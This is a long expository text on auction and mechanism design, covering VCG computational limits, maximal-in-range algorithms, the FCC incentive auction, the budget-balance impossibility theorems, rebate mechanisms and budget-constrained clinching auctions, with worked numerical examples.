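A bidder may also omit something from a report because they have never thought of it. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, give an example with one item and two bidders. The first values the item at 2. The second values it at 1, but would value it at 3 if they knew of a use that only the first bidder has thought of. In a second-price auction, both bid honestly, and the first bidder wins at a price of 1 and gains 1. If the first bidder mentioned that use, the second would bid 3 and win, and the first would gain nothing. The first bidder therefore keeps quiet and gets the item, even though the second would value it more if they knew of the use.

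The problem also arises when a buyer invites bids for a building project. One contractor quotes 23 for task *a* and 41 for task *b*, a total of 64. Another quotes 38 for *b* and 29 for *c*, a total of 67. The totals can't be compared because each contractor has overlooked a task. Pram and Schipper propose that a mediator collect the reports, tell all the bidders which factors the reports mention, and let them add to their reports without contradicting their earlier ones. The first contractor might then add 15 for *c*, for a total of 79. The rounds continue until nobody adds anything, and the mediator chooses the efficient outcome given the final reports.

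VCG payments give bidders a reason to report their values honestly, but no reason to mention new factors. The mechanism therefore adds a reward when only one bidder is first to report every factor on the final list. The reward is large enough to cover what that bidder could lose by reporting them, and the other bidders split the cost equally. With pivot payments, the organiser never runs a deficit.

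Pram and Schipper prove that full and honest reporting is a conditional dominant strategy, meaning that at every stage it is at least as good as any other continuation the bidder can conceive of, whatever the others do. The proof uses the fact that bidders can hide a factor they know about but cannot describe one they have never thought of.

Taking part can still leave a bidder worse off than they expected. In the example with one item, the reward must be at least 1, because the first bidder gives up that much by mentioning the other use. The second bidder pays this reward on top of the price of 2, so at best they break even on an item worth 3 to them. A bidder who suspects they have overlooked something may therefore prefer to stay out.

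## Solving the allocation problem, exactly or approximately

The organiser of a VCG auction has to find the allocation with the highest total reported value, which is called winner determination. Calculating the payments takes one more optimisation for each winner, so an auction with 40 winners involves 41 optimisation problems. The proof that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy assumes that these problems are solved exactly.

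### How hard the problem is

When bidders can bid on any bundle, winner determination is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the bids. Finding one would also give polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of other problems that have none so far.

One of those problems is to find the largest group of guests at a party in which no two know each other. An auction could solve it with one item for each pair of acquaintances and one bidder for each guest. Each bidder offers 1 for the bundle of items for every pair they belong to. Two acquaintances both need the item for their pair, so they cannot both win. The largest possible set of winners is therefore the largest group of guests who don't know each other.

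Identical units can be hard to allocate too. Suppose a seller has 10 units. One bidder offers 10 for six units, and two others want five units each and offer 8 and 7. The first bidder pays the most per unit, but accepting that bid leaves four units unsold, while the other two bids bring in 15. Choosing which bids to accept is the knapsack problem, which is also NP-hard. It is manageable with thousands of units, but a sale of bonds may involve billions.

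NP-hardness rules out a fast algorithm only if P and NP differ, and whether they do was still an open question in early December 2026 (Quanta Magazine, December 2026, *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture*). Some bounds on running times rest instead on the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 (Lance Fortnow, October 2026, *The Exponential Time Refutation*), so those bounds are no longer supported. None of the results below relies on the hypothesis.

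The allocation problem is easy in some restricted cases. If each bidder wants at most one item, the organiser only has to match bidders to items, which standard methods do quickly. Allocation is also easy when the items are substitutes for every bidder.

For identical units, the organiser can get as close to the best allocation as desired. Nisan (2014), in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, describes a method based on rounding. With ten bidders and a permitted loss of 1%, the organiser rounds every value down to a multiple of one thousandth of the highest value. Each bidder then loses at most one step, so the total loss is at most 1% of the highest value, and therefore of the maximum welfare. The organiser then finds the fewest units needed to reach each possible rounded total. There are at most 10,000 such totals, however many units are for sale.

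No such general method exists when the items differ. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* cites a proof that guaranteeing much more than 1/√*m* of the maximum welfare for *m* items is also NP-hard.

These results describe the worst case, and organisers can solve many actual auctions exactly. For example, researchers could calculate the maximum welfare for the simulated sale of 98 licences mentioned earlier. But Nisan warns that when the items differ, computation can become a bottleneck even at the modest numbers of items common in practice. A typical solver keeps the best allocation it has found so far and an upper limit on the value any allocation could achieve. If the allocation's value equals the limit, the allocation is optimal. If the organiser has to stop early, the difference between them shows how far the allocation's value could be from the maximum.

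### Why a nearly optimal allocation is not enough

When the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was preparing a large spectrum auction, it had programs that found solutions with a proven efficiency of 97%. According to Nisan, putting these solutions into the VCG formula gave nonsensical payments, some of them negative.

A VCG payment is the difference between two totals, and a small percentage error in either can exceed the payment. Suppose the other bidders could get a total value of 1,000 without a certain winner and get 990 when that winner takes part, so the winner should pay 10. If the organiser finds an allocation worth only 97% of the first total, the payment becomes 970 − 990 = −20, and the seller pays the winner 20. Teytelboym, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Auctions*, point out that even very accurate approximations can make the payments arbitrarily wrong.

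Approximation also gives bidders reasons to lie. Nisan and Ronen illustrate this with a single item that is worth $2 million to Alice, $1.7 million to Bob and $1 million to Carol. A poor algorithm gives the item to the second-highest bidder, who pays the third-highest bid. If everyone is honest, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice could gain $1 million by bidding $1.5 million, which would make her the second-highest bidder. Bob would then bid less than Alice, and so on. If Alice ends up bidding $1.1 million and Bob $0.9 million, Carol wins. No bidder has a dominant strategy, and the result depends on what they expect each other to bid.

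More sensible algorithms have the same problem. In an example from Nisan, two bidders compete for two identical units. Each values one unit at 1.9 and two at 3.1, so the best allocation gives them one each, for a total of 3.8. An algorithm that first rounds these values down to 1 and 3 gives both units to one bidder. The winner pays 3.1, the other bidder's value for both units, and gains nothing. If one bidder instead reports a value of 3 for one unit as well as for two, the algorithm gives each bidder one unit. The misreporting bidder then pays 3.1 − 1.9 = 1.2 and gains 0.7.

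The lie helps the bidder because it raises the true total from 3.1 to 3.8. With VCG payments, a false report helps a bidder only if it makes the algorithm choose an allocation with a higher sum of the bidder's true value and the others' reported values. But a bidder can easily misjudge what will help, and two bidders who both try to correct the algorithm may make the allocation worse.

### Which algorithms keep VCG truthful

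A maximal-in-range algorithm always finds the best outcome within a fixed set, so VCG payments keep it truthful. Nisan and Ronen prove a near converse for combinatorial auctions. If an auction with VCG payments is truthful, its algorithm must be maximal in its range for all valuations except those under which two allocations have exactly the same total value.

The range is the set of allocations the algorithm can produce. Suppose that, for some reports *v*, the best allocation in the range is *y*, but the algorithm picks another. Since *y* is in the range, the algorithm picks it for some other reports *w*. Let *z* be the same reports as *v*, except that each bidder gives the same enormous value to every bundle containing their share of *y*.

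1. Start from *w* and change only bidder 1's report, from *w*₁ to *z*₁. Suppose the algorithm now picks some other allocation *x*. If *x* has a lower total than *y* under the new reports, a bidder with true valuation *z*₁ would gain by reporting *w*₁ to get *y*.
2. If *x* has a higher total, it must give bidder 1 at least their share of *y*, because that share is worth so much. Bidder 1 reports the same enormous value for both bundles, so the others must report a higher total for *x*. A bidder with true valuation *w*₁ would then gain by reporting *z*₁. Both cases contradict truthfulness, so the algorithm still picks *y*.
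3. Changing the other bidders' reports one at a time in the same way shows that the algorithm picks *y* for *z*.
4. Now change the reports from *z* to *v*, again one bidder at a time. At every stage *y* is still the best allocation in the range. If the algorithm stopped picking *y* when bidder *i* changed to *v*ᵢ, a bidder with that true valuation would gain by reporting *z*ᵢ instead. The algorithm therefore picks *y* for *v*, which contradicts the assumption.

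The proof requires that bidders can report arbitrarily high values, and Nisan and Ronen leave open whether the theorem holds when values have an upper limit. They also extend the theorem to affine maximisers.

As a result, every truthful VCG-based auction that is not fully optimal sometimes fails to give an item to the only bidder who wants it. Its range must omit some allocation, since otherwise it would always find the best one. Suppose the omitted allocation gives item A to bidder 1 and item B to bidder 2. If bidder 1 wants only A, bidder 2 wants only B and nobody else wants either, at least one of them will not get the item they want.

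If P and NP differ, every fast and truthful VCG-based auction for arbitrary bundles has this defect. Greedy methods and local search, which improves an allocation by small changes, would normally find the obvious allocation in such a case, so they cannot be truthful with VCG payments. The theorem does not determine how often a truthful auction withholds items, and an organiser who chooses the range well may rarely see it happen.

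The result is worse for a buyer who wants to minimise costs. Suppose two suppliers have costs of 10 and 12, and the algorithm picks the more expensive one. If that supplier's cost were 1,000, a truthful VCG-based mechanism would still have to pick it. Otherwise the supplier could report 1,000 when its cost was 12, lose the contract, and gain 2 because its payment depends on total cost. Nisan and Ronen use this argument to prove that, for a broad class of purchasing problems with no upper limit on costs, a truthful VCG-based mechanism is either optimal or can be arbitrarily far from optimal.

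### Choosing a range that is easy to search

Maximal-in-range algorithms can still be useful if the organiser finds a range that is small enough to search but always contains a good allocation. Dobzinski and Nisan do this for identical units. With *n* bidders, they divide the units into *n*² equal lots and find the best allocation of whole lots. For ten bidders and a million units, that means 100 lots of 10,000 units, so each bidder has to value only 100 quantities.

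This always achieves at least half the maximum welfare. In the best allocation without lots, let *j* be the bidder who receives the most units, at least 1/*n* of them.

- If *j* accounts for at least half the total value, giving everything to *j* achieves half the maximum.
- Otherwise, take away *j*'s units and use them to round everyone else up to whole lots. Each of the others needs less than one extra lot, or 1/*n*² of the units, so *j*'s share is enough. The others then have at least the value they had before, which is more than half the maximum.

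A maximal-in-range algorithm can guarantee more than half of the maximum total value only with communication proportional to the number of units. Suppose its range omits the allocation that gives 300,000 units to one bidder and 700,000 to the other. If each bidder wants exactly that many and values them at 1, the algorithm achieves 1 instead of 2. To guarantee more than half, the range must therefore include every way of dividing all the units between two bidders. The algorithm then solves the two-bidder problem exactly, which requires that much communication. This limit applies even to an organiser with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't depend on whether P equals NP.

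When bidders submit short lists of quantities with prices, an algorithm by Dobzinski and Nisan can get as close to the maximum as desired. It tries every group of up to *t* bidders with every combination of quantities from their lists, and sells the remaining units to the other bidders in equal lots. It guarantees at least 1 − 1/(*t* + 1) of the maximum, or 90% if *t* is 9. But with 20 bidders who submit ten bids each, there are 167,960 groups of nine and a billion combinations of bids for each group. The running time grows exponentially with the precision, and Dobzinski and Nisan prove that no maximal-in-range algorithm can avoid such steep growth unless P equals NP.

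The 2026 system for ad feeds by Elahi and colleagues uses the same idea.

### Limits when the items differ

With *k* bidders, selling everything as one lot guarantees 1/*k* of the maximum total value. In *Amplified Hardness of Approximation for VCG-Based Mechanisms*, Dughmi, Fu and Kleinberg (2018) prove that, for different items, no fast maximal-in-range algorithm can guarantee a larger share if even the two-bidder problem is too hard to approximate arbitrarily well. This applies to submodular and subadditive valuations, among others, for any fixed number of bidders.

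To beat 1/*k*, an algorithm needs a large and varied range. Dughmi and colleagues show that such a range must contain every way of dividing some sizeable set of the items among several bidders. A deterministic algorithm with this range could therefore be used to solve smaller allocation problems exactly, by giving bidders no value for the other items. The proof assumes that NP-complete problems remain hard for algorithms that receive a short hint for each input size, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP and also unproved.

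The table compares what fast algorithms can guarantee if everyone happens to be honest with what maximal-in-range algorithms can guarantee.

| Sale | Share of maximum welfare with honest reports | Best share for a maximal-in-range algorithm | Assumption behind the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical units, any valuations | any share below 1 | 1/2 | none |
| Identical units, subadditive valuations | any share below 1 | about 3/4 | none |
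| Different items, submodular valuations, *k* bidders | at least 1/2 | 1/*k* | NP-complete problems are hard even with hints |
| Different items, additive values up to a cap, *k* bidders | any share below 1 | 1/*k* | NP-complete problems are hard even with hints |

The last row is the most striking because the best allocation for such bidders is easy to approximate, so the whole loss comes from requiring truthfulness with VCG payments.

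Other payment rules might do better, but some limits also apply to them. Nisan presents a 2003 result by Lavi, Mu'alem and himself about truthful auctions of *m* identical units to two bidders. It covers auctions that always sell every unit and guarantee some fixed share, above half, of the maximum total value. If the organiser can only ask bidders what particular quantities are worth to them, such an auction needs at least *m* questions in the worst case.

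The proof starts from the fact that, once bidder 2's report is fixed, a truthful auction in effect offers bidder 1 a price for each quantity and awards the quantity with the largest gain. Nisan shows that for some report by bidder 2, every quantity must have a price, and larger quantities must have higher prices. If bidder 1's answers so far make all the quantities equally attractive, any quantity the organiser has not asked about might be better than the rest, so the organiser has to ask about all of them. In 2014 it was still an open question whether an auction that may leave units unsold could avoid asking about every quantity.

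### Simpler bidders and random outcomes

Truthful approximation is much easier if each bidder wants one fixed quantity and has no use for less. An auction is then truthful if it satisfies two conditions:

- A winner who raises their bid or asks for fewer units still wins.
- Each winner pays the lowest bid with which they would still have won.

The organiser can therefore use any algorithm that meets the first condition, without VCG payments. Careless rounding of bids can violate that condition. In Nisan's example, 12 units are for sale. Three bidders each offer $7 for four units, and four others each offer $5.90 for three. If the organiser rounds every bid down to a multiple of one seventh of the highest bid, the steps are $1 and the first group wins by 21 steps to 20. If one of the $7 bidders raises their bid to $7.10, the steps become slightly larger than $1. That bid still counts as seven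 steps, but the two remaining $7 bids now count as only six each. The second group then wins by 20 steps to 19, so the bidder loses by bidding more.

Briest, Krysta and Vöcking solved this by trying every step size that is a power of two and keeping the best result, so the available step sizes do not depend on the bids. Their auction is fast and truthful, and gets as close to the maximum as the organiser likes. The method does not extend to bidders who would accept either of two quantities at different prices.

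Randomness helps when bidders have more complicated valuations. The organiser can fix a set of lotteries over allocations in advance, choose the one with the highest expected total value, and charge VCG payments calculated from expected values. Bidders then maximise their expected utility by reporting truthfully. Dughmi and colleagues report that Dobzinski and Dughmi used such lotteries to get arbitrarily close to the maximum total value for identical units, where deterministic maximal-in-range algorithms cannot guarantee more than half. The only random step in their auction is cancelling the whole sale with some probability.

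This works only if bidders care only about averages. A bidder who dislikes risk might prefer to misreport, and an organiser selling radio licences may find it hard to explain why a coin toss cancelled the auction. Choosing at random among auctions that are each truthful avoids the first problem, because honesty is best whichever auction is chosen. But such auctions are less powerful, and Dughmi and colleagues' limit of 1/*k* also applies to random choices among maximal-in-range algorithms, even if the sale may also be cancelled at random.

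### The second-chance mechanism

Nisan and Ronen propose a way to keep an ordinary approximate algorithm. A bidder gains from lying only when the lie improves the allocation, so their mechanism lets bidders suggest such improvements openly.

1. The organiser publishes the algorithm and a time limit.
2. Each bidder submits a valuation and an appeal, a small program that takes everyone's reports and proposes different ones to feed to the algorithm.
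3. The organiser runs the algorithm on the original reports and on the reports each appeal proposes.
4. The organiser chooses whichever of these allocations has the highest total value according to the original reports, and charges VCG payments.

In the example with two units, a bidder can honestly report 1.9 and 3.1 and submit an appeal that replaces these values with 3 and 3. The original reports lead to a total of 3.1 and the appeal leads to 3.8, so the organiser splits the units. The bidder gains 0.7, as they would have by lying. If the false values had led to a worse allocation, the organiser would have ignored the appeal, whereas a bidder who had lied would have had to accept the result.

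When everyone is honest, the outcome is at least as good as the algorithm's own. But an honest bidder could still lose money if their report led the algorithm to a poor allocation. To prevent this, one version also runs the algorithm with each bidder's values set to zero in turn and considers the resulting allocations.

Honesty is not a dominant strategy here, because a bidder with unlimited computing power might find a useful lie. Nisan and Ronen instead call an action feasibly dominant if the bidder knows of no situation in which another action would be better. They prove that an honest report with a suitable appeal is feasibly dominant if the bidder's knowledge concerns only the algorithm and the time limit is long enough for the appeal to test the lies the bidder knows about. Through the appeal, the organiser considers every allocation those lies would have produced and compares them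 using the bidder's true values.

The argument does not cover a bidder who knows what appeals the others will submit and might lie to make those appeals work better. Nisan and Ronen considered this unlikely, but they had not tested the mechanism on anyone. In his 2014 survey, Nisan was unconvinced by attempts to define truthfulness for bidders with limited computing power, because it is unclear how to compare algorithms with different running times on different inputs.

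The basic mechanism also assumes that bidders can report their whole valuations. *Mechanism Design with Incomplete Languages* (Ronen, 2001) extends it to bidders who cannot. The difficulty is comparing the proposed allocations. If the form takes only one price per item, the organiser might value a pair at 10 when it is worth 9 to the bidder, and so reject a better allocation that an appeal had found. But with ten bidders there are at most 11 allocations to compare, so for this last step the organiser needs each bidder's accurate value for at most 11 bundles.

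### The US incentive auction

In 2017 the FCC completed an auction in which it bought broadcasting rights from television stations so it could sell the spectrum to mobile phone companies. Stations that did not sell would stay on the air but might have to move to another channel. Milgrom, who led the design, describes it in *Auction Research Evolving* (2020).

To run a VCG auction, the FCC would have had to find the set of stations whose removal cost the least and left room for all the others. About 130,000 pairs of the roughly 2,400 stations could not share a channel without interference. Even checking whether a given set of stations fits into the available channels is an NP-complete problem, a form of graph colouring. Finding the cheapest set to remove is harder still in practice, so Milgrom concluded that the auction could not rely on optimisation.

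The FCC used a descending clock auction instead. It offered each station a high price and then lowered the offers round by round. A station that rejected an offer stayed on the air and could not return to the auction. Before lowering a station's price, the FCC checked whether that station would still fit alongside those that had already left the auction. If it would not fit, or the check took too long, the FCC stopped lowering its price. Stations still in the auction at the end sold at their last price.

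Suppose three stations, East, Middle and West, have only one channel left between them. Middle interferes with East and West, but East and West do not interfere with each other. Staying on the air is worth 5 to East, 8 to Middle and 4 to West. The efficient solution is to buy out Middle.

If all three prices fall together from 10, Middle leaves the auction just below 8. East and West no longer fit, so the FCC buys both at about 8 each, and two stations together worth 9 go off the air instead of one worth 8. But if Middle's price is always twice the others' because it blocks more stations, East leaves first, just below 5. Middle no longer fits and sells for about 10, and West then leaves at 4. This outcome is efficient, although VCG would have paid Middle only 9. The FCC also set different prices for different stations, using a scoring rule.

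An owner with one station should accept every offer above the station's value and reject every offer below it, whatever the scores. Milgrom calls this strategy obvious because the owner never has to work out how the others' decisions affect the price. No group of owners can all gain by deviating together. The guarantee does not cover an owner with several stations, who might keep one on the air to raise the price of another.

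The clock auction needed only yes-or-no checks on whether stations fitted, and it remained truthful even when a check ran out of time. Kevin Leyton-Brown and his students wrote checking algorithms that were about 1,000 times faster than the best commercial ones. According to Teytelboym and colleagues, the auction freed 70 megahertz of spectrum for mobile use and another 14 for unlicensed devices. Broadcasters received $10 billion, and the US Treasury made $7 billion after the FCC's expenses.

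Milgrom and three colleagues later simulated the auction with station values inferred from the actual bids. They found that it was highly efficient and that a Vickrey auction would have paid broadcasters much more. Several of the four had helped design the auction. The inferred values are also only estimates, because an owner who is still willing to sell at some price reveals only that they value the station at less than that.

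## Balancing the money, and bidders who cannot pay their value

The US incentive auction made a profit for the Treasury, but an organiser who runs a VCG mechanism between buyers and sellers usually loses money. When a group uses VCG to make a decision for itself, the mechanism collects money that the group cannot keep. A mechanism is budget-balanced if its payments sum to zero, and weakly budget-balanced if the organiser never loses money.

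Economists also use the word "budget" for a limit on how much a bidder can pay, which may be less than an outcome is worth to them. Such a limit can leave a bidder without a dominant strategy, even if the organiser doesn't need the payments to balance.

### Deficits in trade, surpluses in public decisions

Suppose a buyer values a painting at 10 and its owner values it at 4, so a sale creates a gain of 6. Under VCG, the buyer pays 4, which is the value the owner loses by giving up the painting. The owner receives 10, which is the value the buyer gets from it. The organiser takes in 4 and pays out 10, a deficit of 6. Because the sale needs both traders, VCG gives each of them the whole gain of 6. That totals 12, but the sale creates only 6, so the organiser has to fund the rest.

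Suppose three neighbours are deciding whether to build a playground. After paying their shares of the cost, they value it at 12, −5 and −4. The total is 3, so the project goes ahead. Without the first neighbour the total would be −9 and the others would cancel it, so the first neighbour pays 9. Neither of the others changes the result, so they pay nothing.

This 9 has to leave the group. If the organiser split it between the other two neighbours, each would receive 4.50. The second could then raise their share to 5.50 by reporting −7 instead of −5, because the project would still go ahead and the first neighbour would pay 11. If the money does leave the group, the three neighbours together gain 3 from the playground and lose 9 in payments, which leaves them 6 worse off than if they had done nothing.

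### The Green-Laffont theorem

Changing the payments does not solve this problem in general. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that no mechanism is truthful, efficient and budget-balanced if participants may attach any values to the outcomes. The proof is short when two people are deciding on a project.

1. A truthful and efficient mechanism must use Groves payments, so each person pays an amount *h* that depends only on the other's report, minus the other's value for the outcome.
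2. The two payments add up to the two *h* terms minus total welfare. For them to sum to zero, the highest total welfare must be the sum of one term that depends only on the first person's value and one that depends only on the second's.
3. A change in the first person's value would then have to change welfare by the same amount whatever the second person's value is.
4. If the second person values the project at 3, lowering the first person's value from 5 to 1 lowers welfare from 8 to 4. If the second person values it at −3, the same change lowers welfare from 2 to 0, because the project no longer goes ahead. The changes are 4 and 2, so the payments cannot always balance.

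With more people, balance requires welfare to be a sum of terms that each leave out at least one person's report. Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, express this requirement as a differential equation and use it to check particular kinds of valuation. They discuss an exception that Groves and Loeb had found. Suppose a group chooses an amount *K* of a public good, and each person values it at *θK* − *K*²/2, where only that person knows *θ*. The highest possible welfare is the square of the sum of the *θ*s, divided by twice the number of people. Multiplying out the square gives terms that involve at most two people's *θ*s. With three people, the organiser can put each term into the payment of someone whose *θ* it does not contain, so the payments can balance. With two people, the payments cannot balance, because the product of their *θ*s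 contains both and so cannot go into either person's payment.

If the valuations are *K* − *θK*² instead, balance is impossible for any number of people. Laffont and Maskin conjectured that the first family was the only non-trivial one that allows balance.

### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

The Green-Laffont theorem requires honesty to be a dominant strategy. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider one buyer and one seller, and require only that honesty be best on average for each trader when the other is honest. But they add the condition that neither trader, knowing their own value, expects to lose by taking part. The traders' values are independent and come from overlapping continuous ranges in which every value is possible. Under these conditions, no mechanism without an outside subsidy can ensure that the item changes hands exactly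 when the buyer values it more.

The proof uses the envelope theorem, like the earlier argument that VCG payments are unique. Suppose each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

1. In an efficient mechanism, a buyer with value *v* trades whenever the seller's value is lower, which has probability *v*. The buyer's expected gain must therefore grow at rate *v*. A buyer with value 0 must not expect to lose, so a buyer with value *v* must expect to gain at least *v*²/2. The average over all buyers is 1/6.
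2. By the same reasoning, the seller must also gain at least 1/6 on average.
3. The traders together must gain at least 1/3, but efficient trade creates only 1/6 on average. Somebody else has to provide the other 1/6.

The VCG deficit equals the gain from trade, so it also averages 1/6. No other efficient mechanism that traders would join needs a smaller average subsidy.

The condition that every value be possible matters. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every efficient trade without a subsidy.

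Without a subsidy, the best mechanism for the uniform case allows trade only if the buyer values the item at least 1/4 more than the seller does. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had already studied a simple game that achieves this. Each trader names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, a buyer with value 1 offers only 3/4, and a seller with value 0 asks for 1/4. The average gain from trade is 9/64, about 84% of what efficient trade would create.

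### Balancing the payments on average beliefs

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found a mechanism that is efficient and exactly balanced. It charges participants for the average effect of their report on the others instead of its actual effect. This average depends only on the participant's own report and the distribution of the others' values, so the others can receive or finance that amount without their own incentives changing.

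In one version for the uniform case, the buyer pays the seller (*r*² − *c*²)/2 + 1/4, where *r* is the buyer's report and *c* is the seller's. The buyer gets the item with probability *r* and pays *r*²/2 plus an amount they cannot affect. If their true value is *v*, their expected gain is *vr* − *r*²/2 minus that amount. This gain is highest when *r* = *v*, so the buyer does best by reporting truthfully. A similar calculation shows the same for the seller.

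Truthful reporting is no longer a dominant strategy. A buyer with value 0.6 who learned that the seller's value was 0.1 would report slightly more than 0.1, get the painting and pay less. The organiser also has to know the distribution of values. A buyer with value 0 would expect to pay 1/12 and get nothing, so would rather stay out. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that no change to the constant of 1/4 can make every buyer and seller willing to take part.

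### Giving up a trade, or somebody's vote

R. Preston McAfee's trade reduction mechanism keeps truthful reporting a dominant strategy and avoids a deficit by sometimes cancelling an efficient trade. Suppose three buyers value a unit at 10, 8 and 7, and three sellers have costs of 2, 4 and 12. In the efficient outcome, the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers, for a total gain of 12. VCG would charge each of these buyers 7 and pay each of these sellers 8, leaving a total deficit of 2.

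McAfee's mechanism first tries the price halfway between the next buyer's value and the next seller's cost, here 9.50. This is too high for the buyer with value 8, so the mechanism cancels the least valuable efficient trade, between that buyer and the seller with cost 4. Their reports set the prices for the remaining trade, so the remaining buyer pays 8 and the remaining seller receives 4. The organiser keeps the difference of 4, and the total gain falls from 12 to 8. If the third seller's cost were 8 instead of 12, the halfway price would be 7.50. Both efficient trades could take place at that price, and the payments would balance.

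If there are *k* efficient trades, cancelling the least valuable one loses at most 1/*k* of the total gain. The mechanism therefore works well in large markets, but it is useless for the painting, because it would cancel the only trade.

For public decisions, a group can keep the money by ignoring one member's report and giving that member everything the others pay. If the neighbours ignore the third one, the other two values sum to 7, the playground goes ahead, and the first neighbour pays 5 to the third. But if they ignore the first neighbour, the other two cancel the project and the group loses a gain of 3. The group has to choose whom to ignore before seeing the reports.

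*Efficiency and budget balance in general quasi-linear domains* (Nath and Sandholm, 2019) calls the ignored person a sink. It proves that every deterministic, truthful and budget-balanced mechanism has a sink if there are at least three options, the mechanism treats all options alike, and values can lie anywhere within fixed limits. The best such mechanism has a worst-case loss per person proportional to 1/*n* for *n* people. In the paper's experiments with real data, choosing the sink at random lost 5 to 100 times less than the worst case.

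### Returning most of the surplus

The mechanism in Cavallo's *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste* keeps honesty and efficiency, and returns part of the money to the participants. Suppose four housemates share a car and value having it on Friday night at 10, 8, 6 and 4. In a second-price auction, the first housemate wins and pays 8. If they divided the 8 equally, each would get back 2, but the second housemate could raise that to 2.40 by bidding 9.60 instead of 8.

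Cavallo instead gives each participant 1/*n* of the second-highest value among the others.

| Housemate's value | Second-highest value among the others | Rebate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 6 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 |

The rebates total 7, so only 1 leaves the house. No bidder's report affects their own rebate, so bidding truthfully is still a dominant strategy. The rebates never total more than the payment, because the second-highest value among the others is never above the second-highest value overall.

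The amount left over is 2/*n* times the difference between the second- and third-highest values. With 100 participants and values up to 10, it is at most 0.20. With four participants it can be large. If the last two housemates had no use for the car, the rebates would total only 4 of the 8 paid. When the objects differ and each participant wants at most one, *Redistribution Mechanisms for Assignment of Heterogeneous Objects* (2014) shows that a version of Cavallo's rule returns at least (*n* − 2*p*)/*n* of the payments for *p* objects. With 20 people and four objects, that is 60%. The paper also notes that another rule has a better worst case when the objects are identical.

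Tacchetti and colleagues use examples of past valuations to train a neural network that sets the rebates. The network calculates each bidder's rebate from the other bidders' reports alone, so honesty remains a dominant strategy however badly the network performs. In their tests, bidders paid less in total than under known auction designs. But training penalises deficits without ruling them out, so an organiser who cannot afford a loss would need a separate safeguard.

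Redistribution depends on limits to the values people can place on outcomes. A safe rebate can use only money that the mechanism would collect whatever the recipient reported. In the auction for the car, one housemate's report cannot push the price below the second-highest value among the others, so the mechanism is sure to collect at least that much. In the playground decision, any one neighbour could support the other two's choice so strongly that nobody would change the result or pay anything, so there is no guaranteed money to return. Cavallo therefore finds that no redistribution is possible when participants may attach any value to any outcome.

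### Using what the organiser already knows

The weakest-type mechanism described earlier can also reduce a deficit by using knowledge about the possible valuations. It calculates each participant's payment by comparing the actual outcome with the outcome under that participant's least helpful possible valuation, instead of the outcome if the participant were absent.

Suppose the organiser knows that the painting is never worth more than 7 to its owner. A sale would then create a gain of at least 10 − 7 = 3, so the mechanism gives the owner only the remaining 3 of the actual gain of 6. The owner receives 7 instead of 10, and the deficit falls from 6 to 3. If the organiser also knows that the buyer values the painting at 8 or more, the buyer pays 8 and the organiser makes a profit of 1. This does not contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, because the two ranges of possible values no longer overlap.

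When the possible valuations form a convex set, if the weakest-type mechanism runs a deficit for some set of values, every other efficient, truthful and individually rational mechanism does too. In a public decision that already has a surplus, however, higher payments only take more money out of the group.

Balcan and colleagues trace the idea to Vijay Krishna and Motty Perry, and extend it to estimates that may be wrong. For example, a homeowners' association raising money for a swimming pool might estimate that a family with children would pay at least $300 to have it within a block of their home. If the estimate is too high, the family may be unwilling to pay the resulting charge. Balcan and colleagues therefore relax each estimate by a random amount, so that welfare and revenue fall gradually as the estimates get worse.

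### A bidder with a spending limit

All the mechanisms above assume quasilinear utility, and therefore no spending limits. Suppose instead that a bidder values one unit at 10 and two identical units at 20, but can spend only 10. Two rivals want one unit each. The bidder could report the true values, or report 10 for one unit and only 10 for both, to avoid bidding more than they can spend.

| Rivals' bids | True values | Values capped at the budget |
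|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | wins both for 6, gains 14 | wins one for 3, gains 7 |
| 8 and 8 | wins both for 16, cannot pay | wins one for 8, gains 2 |

Neither report is dominant. A compromise of 10 for one unit and 15 for both would work in these two cases, but not in all. If the rivals bid 6 and 2, the bidder wants both units, which cost 8. To win them, the bidder must report at least 6 more for both units than for one, and the compromise reports only 5 more. But if both rivals bid 6, any report that meets this condition wins either both units for 12, which the bidder cannot afford, or no units, unless there is a tie. The bidder would have preferred one unit for 6.

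Ausubel and Milgrom show that a limit on bids can cause trouble even if the bidder could always afford the VCG payment. Bidder A values each of two licences at $1 billion and has a budget of $1.2 billion. Bidder B offers $800 million for one licence, and bidder C offers either $1.1 billion for one or nothing. With honest bids, A would pay $800 million in either case. If A may not bid more than $1.2 billion for any package, however, its best bid for a single licence depends on what C does. If C bids nothing, A has to bid less than $400 million for a single licence to win both. If C bids $1.1 billion, A has to bid more than $800 million for a single licence to win anything.

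Bidders never have to pay under the Groves mechanism that sets every *h* to zero, so they can all report truthfully whatever their budgets are, but the organiser runs a very large deficit.

### The clinching auction

Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan (2012), in *Multi-unit auctions with budget limits*, look for a mechanism that respects both the bidders' limits and the organiser's. They replace efficiency with Pareto optimality. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other affordable outcome makes someone better off without making a bidder or the seller worse off. With identical units, this means the seller sells every unit and no bidder holds a unit that someone with a higher value could still afford to buy from them.

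When everyone knows the budgets, a version of Ausubel's clinching auction meets this condition and is truthful. The price per unit rises, and each bidder demands as many units as their remaining money will buy, until the price reaches their value. Whenever the others' total demand falls below the number of units left, a bidder buys, or "clinches", the difference at the current price.

Suppose two bidders value each of two units at 20. Alice has a budget of 10 and Bob has 14.

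1. Up to a price of 5, each can afford both units, so nobody clinches anything.
2. Above 5, Alice can afford only one unit. Bob clinches the other for 5 and has 9 left.
3. Both now want the last unit. The price rises to 9, where Bob runs out of money, and Alice gets the unit for 9.

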